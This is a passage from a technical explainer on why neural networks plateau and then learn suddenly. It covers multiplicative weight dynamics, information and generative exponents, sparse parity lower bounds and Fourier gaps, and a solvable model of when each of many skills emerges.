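A weight of 1 does not look small, but each block also contains $n'-1$ irrelevant weights of the same size. Their combined contribution is random noise of size about $\sqrt{n'}$. A block's linear function has the correct sign unless this noise outweighs the relevant bit, and the network answers wrongly when an odd number of blocks have the wrong sign. With $q$ for the probability that the noise in a block is smaller than $v$, the error works out as

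$$\text{error}\approx\tfrac12-\tfrac12\,q^m,\qquad q\approx0.8\,\frac{v}{\sqrt{n'}}\ \text{ while } v \text{ is well below } \sqrt{n'}.$$

The plateau theorem follows from these two results. The error cannot fall below 49% until $q^m$ reaches 0.02, which requires $v$ to grow to a value $b$ proportional to $\sqrt{n'}$. Growing from $b$ to infinity takes time $b^{-(m-2)}/(m-2)$, a share $b^{-(m-2)}$ of the total. Since $b\propto\sqrt{n'}$, this share is proportional to $n'^{\,1-m/2}$.

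For four blocks of 100 bits, $q$ has to reach about 0.38, which happens when $v$ is about 5. That leaves $1/25$ of the training time, so the error stays at 49% or more for about 96% of training. The formula $n'^{\,1-m/2}$ alone would give a remaining fraction of 1%, but the constant in front of it, which depends on the 49% threshold, is about 4 here. With four blocks of 10,000 bits, only about 0.04% of the time remains. With three blocks of 100 bits, roughly 30% remains, so the plateau is much less striking.

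The exactness depends on several special choices. The architecture is built with one relevant bit in each block. The relevant weights must also start with a positive product, which happens in half of all random draws. If they start at equal size with a negative product, they shrink towards zero together and the network never learns. Barak and colleagues prove the same plateau, up to logarithmic factors, for normally distributed initial weights, still assuming a positive product. The correlation loss also matters, because squared error would add a term that shrinks all the weights, as in the rank-one matrix, so the irrelevant ones would no longer stay fixed.

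They also move under SGD, because a small batch does not average the noise to zero. The proof for SGD therefore uses steps so small that random drift rarely moves any weight by more than one half. It guarantees success at any batch size within on the order of $n'^{\,2m-1}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For four blocks of 100 bits, this very loose upper limit is $10^{14}$ steps.

### Finding one direction in many dimensions

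The same growth law appears in a model with no explicit product. Suppose the inputs $x$ are random vectors in $d$ dimensions with independent, normally distributed entries, and the label is $y=f(\theta\cdot x)$ for a hidden unit vector $\theta$. The learner is a single neuron $f(w\cdot x)$ with the same function $f$, and training turns its direction $w$ towards $\theta$. The overlap $c=w\cdot\theta$ measures progress, and it starts near 0 and rises to 1.

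Ben Arous and colleagues show that the average squared error depends on $w$ only through this overlap:

$$\text{loss}(c)=\text{constant}-2\sum_{j\ge1}h_j^2\,c^{\,j}.$$

The $h_j$ are the coefficients of $f$ in the Hermite polynomials, which begin (up to scaling) with $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$ and are uncorrelated with one another for normally distributed $z$. The information exponent $k$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $h_j\neq0$. Near $c=0$ the loss therefore falls like $c^k$, and the overlap grows as

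$$\frac{dc}{dt}\propto c^{\,k-1}.$$

A $k$-th power is a product of $k$ equal factors, so the neuron learns as if it had $k$ components. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction overlaps with $\theta$ by about $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=10{,}000$ this is 0.01, the starting value in the table above. The wait under gradient flow on the average loss is therefore about 4.6, 100 and 5,000 for $k=2$, 3 and 4, up to constants.

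In online SGD, which uses each example once, noise also limits the step size. Ben Arous and colleagues take steps of size $\delta/d$ and rescale $w$ to length 1 after each one. Growing from the initial overlap then takes about $T=d^{k/2}/\delta$ steps for $k\ge3$, while the noise accumulates to about $\delta\sqrt T/d$. To keep the noise below the starting overlap of $1/\sqrt d$, $\delta$ can be at most $\sqrt{d/T}$. Substituting this into the expression for $T$ gives $T=d^{\,k-1}$. The proven thresholds for leaving the search phase are of order $d$ examples for $k=1$, $d\ln d$ for $k=2$ and $d^{\,k-1}$ for $k\ge3$, with some extra logarithmic factors in the guarantees of success. For $d=10{,}000$, these are roughly 10,000 examples for $k=1$, 100,000 for $k=2$ and 100 million for $k=3$.

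Small changes to $f$ can change the exponent. The function $z^3$ has $k=1$ because $z^3$ is correlated with $z$. Subtracting $3z$ removes that correlation and raises $k$ to 3. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, runs on $z^3-3z$ from a random start received 30,000 examples per dimension, 90 million in all, and used almost all of them on the search. Runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly within 500 examples per dimension, and did about equally well on $z^3-3z$ and $z^2$.

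Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that the search can end abruptly for even functions with $k>2$. As $d$ grows, almost all of the change happens in a vanishing fraction of the waiting time, even in a network that learns many directions together.

### Shortening the search

The threshold $d^{\,k-1}$ does not depend on rescaling $w$ after each step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound for standard SGD that matches it up to logarithmic factors. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) reduces the number of examples needed to about $d^{\,k/2}$ by averaging the loss over a region around the current weights, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise near the start. This is roughly the limit for any reasonably fast method that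 uses the labels only by correlating them with functions of the input.

Using the same examples twice can break that limit. Lee, Oko and colleagues explain why in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), using a neuron whose weights start at zero. The first step on an example adds a multiple of $y\,x$ to the weights. When the neuron receives the same $x$ again, its response is proportional to the label $y$. This response passes through the activation function, so the second gradient contains a non-linear function of $y$.

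A function of the label can have a correlation with $z$ that the label itself lacks. For $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $y\,z$ is zero, but the average of $y^3z$ is 324. The generative exponent $k^*$ is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is 1 for this $y$ and at most 2 for every polynomial. Lee and colleagues prove that a version of SGD that reuses batches learns any polynomial of one hidden direction from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

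| Method | Examples for $k\ge3$ | For $z^3-3z$ with $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Online SGD | $d^{\,k-1}$ | 100 million |
| Online SGD on a smoothed loss | $d^{\,k/2}$ | 1 million |
| SGD with reused batches | $d^{\,k^*-1}$, but at least $d$ | 10,000 |

(The table leaves out constants and logarithms.)

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect after only two steps. In 5,000 dimensions, two steps on the same 15,000 examples gave a clear overlap for the third Hermite polynomial, while training with a fresh batch at each step learned nothing. Neither method worked for the fourth polynomial. It is even, so every transformation of its label is also even and uncorrelated with $z$.

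Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that the gain also requires a large enough learning rate. With small steps, the non-linear term becomes negligible and training needs as many examples as online SGD. With a large learning rate for the second layer, they obtain a similar gain without reusing any examples. The effect of reuse is less clear in the limit of very small steps on a fixed dataset. The best guarantees that Tsiolis and colleagues cite for this case still depend on $k$, but Dandi and colleagues expect reuse to help there too. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes how noisy gradient descent on very wide networks can learn from the fewest examples possible, though it may require exponential memory or running time.

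Many passes over the data can also help with even functions, but the benefit is smaller. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, study $z^2$, where $k=k^*=2$ and online SGD needs about $d\ln d$ examples. Full-batch gradient flow with the correlation loss does not lower this number. If the function is capped at large values, full-batch gradient flow needs only a number of examples proportional to $d$, while online SGD still needs the extra factor of $\ln d$. Their guarantee for squared error with the capped function uses on the order of $\ln d$ gradient steps, so full-batch training saves data but does not remove the logarithmic delay of a two-component task.

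Transforming the label cannot make sparse parity easier to learn, because the label takes only two values. Any function of a two-valued label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so a relevant bit that is uncorrelated with the label is also uncorrelated with every function of it.

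## Sparse parity: learning when no single input helps

An ordinary network has to build its own product before it can learn a sparse parity. With each of the $n$ random input bits coded as $-1$ when it is on and $+1$ when it is off, the label is the product of the $m$ relevant ones,

$$y=\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ is the hidden set. The learner has to find $S$, or at least behave as if it had.

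Here is the whole task for three bits, of which the first two are relevant, along with three wrong guesses:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Label $x_1x_2$ | Guess $x_1$ | Guess $x_1x_3$ | Guess $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | + | + | − | − |
| + | − | + | − | + | + | − |
| + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| − | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| − | + | − | − | − | + | + |
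| − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| − | − | − | + | − | + | − |

All three guesses are near misses. One omits a relevant bit, one swaps a relevant bit for an irrelevant one, and one adds an irrelevant bit. Each matches the label in four of the eight rows, which is chance accuracy.

This holds for any $n$ and $m$. Multiply the label by the guess $\chi_{S'}$. Bits that belong to both sets appear twice and cancel, because $x_i^2=1$, which leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one set. A product of independent random signs averages to zero, so

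$$\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\big]=\begin{cases}1 & S'=S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A guess with nine of the ten relevant bits therefore scores exactly as well as a guess with none, so a learner can't use the score to find the relevant bits one at a time.

Sparse parity takes few examples to learn. With 50 bits and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 candidate sets, and each example contradicts about half of the wrong ones. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit is about 0.02. Without noise, Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits in polynomial time for any $m$, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in $n$ unknowns (is bit $i$ relevant or not?). Sparse parity is hard only for certain kinds of algorithm, including gradient descent.

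### What the statistical query bound rules out

In the statistical query model, a learner picks a function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and receives its average over the data, accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. A gradient is a list of such averages, so a lower bound on queries also limits gradient descent with noisy gradients.

The bound itself takes only a few lines. Since $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, any query splits into $q_0(x)+y\,g(x)$, where $g$ also stays between $-1$ and $1$. Only the second part depends on the hidden set, through the correlation $\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)]$. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of these correlations, summed over all possible sets, come to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ sets can then have a correlation larger than $\tau$. For every other set, the average of $q_0$ alone is an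 acceptable answer. A learner that keeps receiving this answer eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates per query, so it needs roughly

$$\text{queries}\;\ge\;\tau^2\binom{n}{m}.$$

With 100 bits, ten of them relevant, there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ possible sets of relevant bits. At a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 sets, so finding the right one takes at least about 1.7 billion queries. For fixed tolerance and $m$, the bound is of order $n^m$, and Barak and colleagues note that it applies to gradient descent on any architecture.

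Greater precision reduces the number of queries, but it has its own cost, because estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples. The number of queries times $1/\tau^2$ must still be at least the number of candidate sets. (SGD with a batch of one example falls outside the strict theorem, since its gradient is not an average.)

### Noisy parity and the algorithms of 2026

Gaussian elimination gets around the bound by using the exact equations, which makes it sensitive to label noise. It works by adding equations together, and if each label flips with probability 10%, a sum of 25 equations is right only 50.2% of the time.

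Barak and colleagues trace a much stronger conjecture about noisy sparse parity to a 2003 paper by Alekhnovich. The conjecture is that every algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(m)}$ steps, meaning at least $n$ raised to the power of some constant times $m$, even when the noise is slight. Several cryptographic schemes rely on it. Unlike the statistical query bound, which is a theorem about one class of algorithms, the conjecture has not been proved.

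The theorem also provides little support for the conjecture. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, gave a slightly subexponential algorithm for noisy parity. When the label can depend only on the first $O(\log n\log\log n)$ bits, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, although no efficient statistical query learner exists for that class, so noise alone does not make the statistical query bound apply to every algorithm.

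The better evidence is that nobody has removed $m$ from the exponent of the running time. Trying every set takes about $(n/m)^m$ steps. Chen, Shu and Zhou report in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* that earlier improvements still needed at least about $(n/m)^{m/2}$ steps. Their own new algorithms are for low noise. When the noise is close to one half, a known algorithm has an exponent of about $0.8m$. All of these results fit the conjecture, which allows any constant in front of $m$.

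In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a conjecture of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH held that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-variable clauses, takes time exponential in the number of variables $v$. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes their algorithms, which take $2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}$ steps, and shows that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

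The refutation does not carry over to noisy parity. ETH concerns the hardest formulas, while the parity conjecture concerns random data, and no known argument derives the conjecture from ETH. The new algorithms are also of little use for solving sparse parity. A direct translation of the problem into a formula has at least one variable per input bit, to record whether the bit is relevant, so solving the formula would take around $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$ steps. For fixed $m$, that is far slower than trying all the sets.

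In noisy $k$-XOR, a closer relative of sparse parity, each equation involves only $k$ variables and the secret may involve all of them, whereas in sparse parity the secret itself is sparse. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) slightly enlarges the range of noise levels and sample sizes for which an algorithm in time $n^{O(k)}$ exists, and cites evidence for a lower bound close to $n^{\Omega(k)}$ at high noise. Much of the range in between remains open. The note also points out that two standard ways of predicting hardness fail on the testing version of this problem, because simple algorithms with a Gaussian elimination step solve cases they predict to be hard.

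Neither result refutes the conjecture for sparse parity, but what happened to ETH is a reason to be cautious about it. Whether the conjecture is true matters less for gradient descent with noisy gradients, because the statistical query bound is proven.

### The Fourier gap

The lower bound is consistent with success in about $n^m$ steps, but it does not show where SGD would get its first useful gradient when no single bit correlates with the label.

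It comes from the non-linearity. The gradient for weight $i$ measures the correlation of the label with bit $i$ *times the neuron's response*, and the response depends on all the bits at once. Barak and colleagues work this out for a single neuron that outputs $w\cdot x$ when that is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU). All weights start at 1 and the loss is the correlation loss $-y\,f(x)$. The downhill slope for weight $i$ is then

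$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[\textstyle\sum_j x_j\ge0]\,\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the bits have a non-negative sum and 0 otherwise. For odd $n$ it equals $\tfrac12(1+\text{Maj}(x))$, where the majority function $\text{Maj}(x)$ is the sign shared by most of the bits.

Now look at $y\,x_i$. If bit $i$ is relevant, it cancels against its own copy in the label and leaves the product of the other $m-1$ relevant bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and the product has $m+1$ bits. For $m\ge2$ the constant 1 in the formula averages out, so the slope is

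$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Maj}\cdot(\text{product of } m-1 \text{ bits})\big]\quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Maj}\cdot(\text{product of } m+1 \text{ bits})\big].$$

These correlations are called Fourier coefficients of the majority function. Majority correlates more strongly with products of a few bits than with products of slightly more. For $m=2$, a relevant slope is half the correlation between a majority vote and one of its voters, whereas an irrelevant slope involves the product of three voters. An irrelevant slope is exactly $(m-1)/(n-m)$ times the size of a relevant one, by known formulas for majority.

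The table gives the absolute values of the slopes for 51 bits. The last column gives the number of examples needed for a relevant slope to be five times the sampling noise, which is usually enough to pick out the right bits.

| Relevant bits $m$ | Slope, relevant bit | Slope, irrelevant bit | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 10 million |
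| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 2.3 billion |

The Fourier gap is the difference in size between the two kinds of coefficient. For majority it is of order $n^{-(m-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes on the order of $n^{m-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. When $m=4$, doubling the number of input bits multiplies the number of examples needed by about eight. Estimating $n$ slopes from $n^{m-1}$ examples takes about $n^m$ operations, which fits the lower bound.

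A real signal can still be too weak to use. The forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes a treasure hunter with a box that shows "warmer" or "colder" when pressed. The answer is true with probability $2^{-100}$ and random otherwise, so the hunter would have to press the box something like $2^{200}$ times to learn one direction reliably. Sparse parity is feasible only because $m$ is small, which keeps the signal strong enough to use.

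The example works only for even $m$. Flipping every bit flips the majority but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged, so majority has zero correlation with any such product. When $m$ is odd and at least 3, $m-1$ and $m+1$ are both even, so every slope is exactly zero. The slopes stay zero for any starting weights, as long as $w\cdot x$ is never exactly zero. A neuron with a bias, a constant added to $w\cdot x$, does not have this symmetry.

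### From a small gap to a large one

The first gradient identifies the relevant bits, but the neuron still has to act on it. A rough calculation shows why the process should speed up. When $n$ is large and no single weight dominates, the slope for a relevant weight is approximately

$$c\,\prod_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}\frac{w_j}{\|w\|},$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the whole weight vector and $c$ depends only on $m$ and the type of neuron. This is the slope of a multiplicative task again. The neuron contains no explicit product, but its threshold acts like one, and each relevant weight learns at a rate set by the others. If all four relevant weights double, each of their slopes grows nearly eightfold. The irrelevant weights enter only through the length $\|w\|$, which keeps the slopes small at first because there are so many of them.

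Whether the relevant weights grow or shrink depends on the sign of $c$ and the sign of the neuron's output weight. For $m=4$ the constant $c$ is negative, so the relevant weights in the example above would shrink. In a neuron with a negative output weight, the slope has the opposite sign and they grow. A network with many neurons usually has neurons of both kinds.

Once a neuron's relevant weights are equal and the rest are negligible, its output depends only on how many relevant bits are on. The output layer can then combine several such neurons with different thresholds into a zigzag that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ as the count increases. With ReLU neurons, $m$ are enough.

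Barak and colleagues prove the first part of this account for a two-layer ReLU network with an even number of relevant bits, a particular symmetric initialization at $\pm1$, and a width that grows like $2^m m$ (up to a logarithmic factor). With batches of order $n^m\log n$ examples, SGD reaches any desired error in a number of iterations that is polynomial in the width, $n$ and one over the error. At that batch size the relevant bits stand out after a single step, so the theorem shows that the signal exists and that a network can use it, but does not reproduce the long plateau of small-batch training.

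With small batches, the gap has to build up over many steps. As long as the weights have not moved far, a steady slope $s$ moves a weight by an amount proportional to $s\,t$ after $t$ steps, while the random part of the gradients moves it in proportion to $\sqrt t$. The steady part exceeds the random part after a number of steps proportional to $1/s^2$, so small batches need about as many examples in total as one large batch. During that time the network's error can remain at 50%.

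### Experiments on standard networks

Barak and colleagues tested many more settings than the theorem covers. They trained 15 network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. The configurations included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 ReLU or polynomial neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sinusoidal response curves, and a network that multiplies $m$ linear functions of the whole input. The disjoint-PolyNet of the previous section is the version of this last network in which each function reads only its own block. They also tried three kinds of random initialization, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples.

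Every combination succeeded, meaning that at least one of four learning rates gave 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples in at least 20% of 25 runs. This standard is lenient, but the task has up to 27,405 candidate sets and nothing in the networks favours functions that depend on only a few bits. Convergence took at most 100,000 steps, and the number of steps fitted a bound of the form $c\,n^{\alpha m}$ with small constants.

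Two-layer networks with only $m$ neurons (the minimum for representing the parity) and a small transformer trained with Adam were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

Nearly all configurations showed a plateau followed by a rapid drop in error. The exceptions were the two wider networks with polynomial neurons, where error fell roughly linearly from the start. So some architectures can learn without a plateau even when no wrong set of bits predicts the label better than chance. These networks may have had less to learn because a polynomial neuron of degree $m$ already contains products of $m$ bits at initialization, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

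In another experiment, deeper networks with polynomial neurons reached near-perfect accuracy when all layers trained together, but could not do better than guessing when the layers were trained greedily, one after another. The earlier layers gave no benefit until later layers could use their outputs.

### Is SGD just searching at random?

The same experiments provide several pieces of evidence against the idea that SGD searches blindly until it happens to hit the right set. This evidence matters because blind search would also produce a plateau followed by sudden success, but without any hidden progress.

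With 50 bits, three of them relevant, about 50 in a million random searches would pick the right set on the first guess, and each later guess would be slightly less likely to be the first success. Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million training runs. The distribution of convergence times had a long tail of slow runs but no matching group of very fast ones.

The source of the variation also supports this. When they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights on different random batches, the loss curves and convergence times were similar, but different initial weights gave quite different times. I would have expected the reverse from a blind search driven by SGD noise, but a process that amplifies a gradient already present at initialization should behave this way.

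The measured times also suggest that training is not a random search through weight space. A random initial network is close to a correct solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$, so such a search should take exponentially long. The measured times instead grew roughly as $n^{O(m)}$, where $m$ is the number of relevant bits. The fitted exponent increased at larger $n$, which would not happen under an exhaustive search over sets of bits. This increase also means that the power law fitted to small problems can't be safely extrapolated to large ones.

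### Progress in the weights

More direct evidence comes from inside the network. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since initialization,

$$\rho(t)=\max_i\,|w_i(t)-w_i(0)|.$$

The total movement of a weight is roughly a running sum of its gradients, so a weight with a small but consistent slope should gradually pull ahead of the others. This measure rose during the plateau, while loss and accuracy showed no progress, and it behaved differently when the network trained on pure noise. It can also be computed without knowing which bits are relevant. The paper also measured the Fourier gaps directly and found them within a small constant factor of the gap for majority. The gaps tended to grow during training, which the paper's theorem does not account for but the product formula above would predict.

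When the networks instead trained repeatedly on a fixed set of far fewer than $n^m$ examples, with some weight decay, they grokked in the older sense, doing well on new inputs only long after they had fitted the training data.

The theory covers much less than the experiments achieved. For 30 bits and four relevant ones, $n^m$ is 810,000, so the theorem's batches would be hundreds of times larger than the largest in the experiments, and some networks learned from one example at a time. The theorem also needs its special $\pm1$ initialization, while normal and uniform initializations worked in practice. A proof for those would need a lower bound on the order $m-1$ Fourier coefficients of a neuron with random weights, and mathematicians know little about such bounds. The disjoint-PolyNet avoids this problem and allows any batch size, but only because the product is built into its architecture.

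### Inputs that restore partial credit

The zero correlations at the start of this section depend on each bit being on half the time. Suppose instead that each bit is on with a small probability $p$. A guess that omits $j$ relevant bits is wrong only when an odd number of those bits are on, which happens with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2p)^j\big)\approx j\,p\quad\text{for small } jp.$$

At $p=0.001$, omitting one bit lowers accuracy by 0.1%, and omitting ten lowers it by about 1%. Including each bit therefore improves accuracy slightly on its own, which makes the task close to additive.

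*Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* uses sparse inputs of this kind. It proves that training converges for a compact network built from products when each of $N$ input bits is on with probability at most $1/N$. In experiments, the method worked for up to 100,000 dimensions. This does not contradict the statistical query bound, which assumes uniformly random bits.

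### Intermediate steps in the data

Another way to restore the missing signal is to show the learner part of the working. Let the relevant bits be $x_1,\dots,x_m$, hidden among the others as before, and let each training example include the running products

$$z_2=x_1x_2,\qquad z_3=z_2x_3,\qquad\dots,\qquad z_m=z_{m-1}x_m=y.$$

The model has to predict these in order, and during training it has the correct earlier values as input when it predicts the next one, as a language model does when it learns from worked solutions. Each step is then a parity of only two visible quantities, either two input bits or one input bit and the previous result.

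With 50 bits and ten relevant ones, a learner that sees only the final label has about 10 billion candidate sets to choose from. If it also sees the running products, it has 1,225 candidate pairs at the first step, 1,653 at the ninth, and about 13,000 across all nine. The Fourier gap is larger too, because each step is a two-bit parity, whose relevant bits stand out after on the order of $n$ examples, compared with $n^9$ for a ten-bit parity. The model can learn the steps in parallel, because it doesn't have to get one right before learning the next.

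Each step is still a task with two components, so it can still start slowly, but the long delay from multiplying ten components disappears. The extra labels remove that delay by providing information about small parts of the hidden set, which the final label alone never does. Whoever writes such data must already know which bits matter.

The learner must also be able to use the intermediate results as inputs. If a network outputs all nine products at once from the original bits, the last one is still a ten-bit parity, and the others help only if the network reuses what it built for them. At test time, a model that writes out its steps relies on its own earlier answers, so one wrong sign flips every later product until a second error cancels it.

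## A solvable model of many skills in time, data and model size

When a network is trained on one sparse parity, its loss plateaus once and then drops. Predicting text takes many skills, some common and some rare, so a theory of sudden learning should also predict when a network learns each one. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a test case for such a theory by putting many parities into one dataset.

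### Many parities in one dataset

Each input in their dataset, multitask sparse parity, consists of control bits and skill bits. There is one control bit for each task, and only the current task's bit is on. The skill bits are random, and the answer is the parity of a few of them. Each task has its own hidden set of relevant positions, so the same skill bits can have different answers for different tasks. Here are three tasks applied to one string of nine skill bits, with $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd as before.

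| Control bits | Skill bits | Relevant positions | Values there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101100101 | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 0 | +1 |
| 010 | 101100101 | 2, 3, 8 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 |
| 001 | 101100101 | 5, 7, 9 | 0, 1, 1 | +1 |

During training, the network receives the control bits, the skill bits and the answer. It has to work out the relevant positions for itself.

Some tasks are much more common than others. The skill of rank $k$ applies to a random input with probability

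$$p_k=A\,k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $A$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With five skills and $\alpha=0.6$, the most common skill accounts for 59% of the data and the rarest for 4.5%.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 tasks, each with three relevant bits out of 100, at $\alpha=0.4$. The rarest task was about 6,000 times rarer than the most common one. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks. Networks did not learn a task if the dataset or the network was smaller than a rough threshold for that task.

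To explain this, Michaud and colleagues treat each skill as a quantum, an indivisible unit that a network either has or lacks. They assume that learning one takes a fixed number of examples and a fixed number of weights. These assumptions match how the trained networks behaved, but do not come from equations for how the weights change during training.

### A pair of weights for each skill

Nam and colleagues supply such equations with the exactly solvable model of 2024 mentioned earlier. They write skill $k$ as a function $g_k$ that equals the correct parity on inputs from task $k$ and zero on all other inputs. In the table above, $g_2$ is 0 in the first row, $-1$ in the second and 0 in the third. The target and the model's output are

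$$f^*=S\sum_k g_k,\qquad f=\sum_k a_k b_k\,g_k,$$

where $S$ is the size of a correct output. The model only has to raise each product $a_kb_k$ to $S$, because the functions $g_k$ are built in.

On an input from task $k$, all the other skill functions are zero, so the model's error is $(S-a_kb_k)\,g_k$. Since $g_k^2=1$ there, the average loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\,(S-a_kb_k)^2 .$$

Each pair of weights appears in only one term, so no skill affects the gradient of another. For an infinite dataset, uncorrelated skill functions would be enough to ensure this. Because the skill functions never overlap, the skills are also exactly independent on any finite dataset, with $p_k$ replaced by the share of training examples that belong to skill $k$.

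Each pair therefore follows the two-component equations from before, slowed down by the skill's frequency. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ start equal, the skill strength $R_k=a_kb_k$ follows a logistic curve with a rate proportional to $p_k$:

$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2p_kSt}} .$$

### When each skill emerges

Nam and colleagues count a skill as emerging when it reaches 5% of its full strength. Setting $R_k/S=0.05$ and solving for the time gives

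$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{2p_kS}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{S/R_k(0)-1}{19}\right).$$

If all skills start at the same small strength, they share the same logarithm, so $\tau_k \propto 1/p_k \propto k^{\alpha+1}$. For $\alpha=0.6$, the emergence times of skills 1 to 5 are in the ratio 1 : 3.0 : 5.8 : 9.2 : 13.1.

The rise from 5% to 95% also takes a time proportional to $1/p_k$, so a rare skill rises more slowly than a common one but has the same abruptness ratio. On a logarithmic time axis, the five curves are copies of one curve, shifted sideways.

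Whether one skill finishes before the next begins depends on the starting strength. If all five skills start at a millionth of their target, skills 1, 2 and 3 each reach 95% before the next skill reaches 5%, but skill 4 is still rising when skill 5 emerges. Neighbouring skills are closer in frequency further down the ranking. Skill 1 is three times as common as skill 2, but skill 4 is only 1.4 times as common as skill 5. So for any starting strength, there is a rank beyond which successive skills overlap.

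### Three constants for what a network has to build

The skill functions are built into the model, so it needs only one example and two weights to learn a skill. A real network has to build each parity from hidden units. Nam and colleagues account for this difference with three constants, one each for time, data and size. They fit each constant to a two-layer network trained on a single skill.

For time, the constant is the 22-fold slowdown mentioned earlier, which multiplies the exponent in the logistic curve by $\mathcal B^2=1/22$.

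For data, they split each $g_k$ into 800 smaller functions, uncorrelated with one another, that add up to $g_k$ in equal parts. The model now has to find 800 coefficients per skill, and each example of the skill provides one equation. With 800 examples it can find them all. With fewer, gradient descent from a small start settles on the smallest coefficients that fit the examples. For $d$ examples of a skill, the paper gives the final strength as

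$$\frac{R}{S}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{800}}\qquad(d<800).$$

At 400 examples the strength is 0.29, and at 760 it is 0.78. The last 40 examples add about as much strength as the first 320.

The square root comes from converting the test loss into a strength with the relation $L_k=\tfrac12(S-R_k)^2$. That relation holds only when the output on a skill is a multiple of $g_k$, but the output of a partly fitted solution also contains other functions. The experiments measure strength as the correlation between the output and $g_k$. By that measure, the same solution has an average strength of $d/800$, which rises linearly and reaches 0.50 at 400 examples and 0.95 at 760.

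In Nam and colleagues' task, three of the 32 bits are relevant, and an exhaustive search could usually identify them from about 20 examples, far fewer than the 800.

For model size, they assume that each skill needs four hidden units and that units go to the most common skills first. A skill with fewer than four units has proportionally less strength. In a network with ten units, skills 1 and 2 would get four units each and reach full strength, skill 3 would get the remaining two and reach half strength, and the rest would get none.

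The table gives the resulting predictions for $\alpha=0.6$. The dataset size is the total number of examples needed to include, on average, 800 examples of the skill.

| Skill | Share of data | Relative emergence time | Dataset size for full strength | Hidden units for full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
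| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

The time and data thresholds spread out in the same way because both are inversely proportional to a skill's frequency. The size thresholds are evenly spaced because frequency determines only the order in which skills get their units.

### Tests on five skills

Nam and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on all five skills together, without refitting the constants. To test the predictions for time, they used 1,000 hidden units, plain SGD and fresh examples at every step, so that neither model size nor data would limit learning. To test the predictions for data and model size, they varied the number of training examples or hidden units and measured the strengths after long training.

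In all three cases, the model predicted roughly where each skill would emerge. The time test is the most demanding because, once training on one skill alone has fixed the constant, the model has no free parameters left to fit the other curves. The five skills should take 1.7, 5.1, 9.8, 15.5 and 22.2 times as long to emerge as a skill that makes up the whole dataset, and in the network they emerged at about those times.

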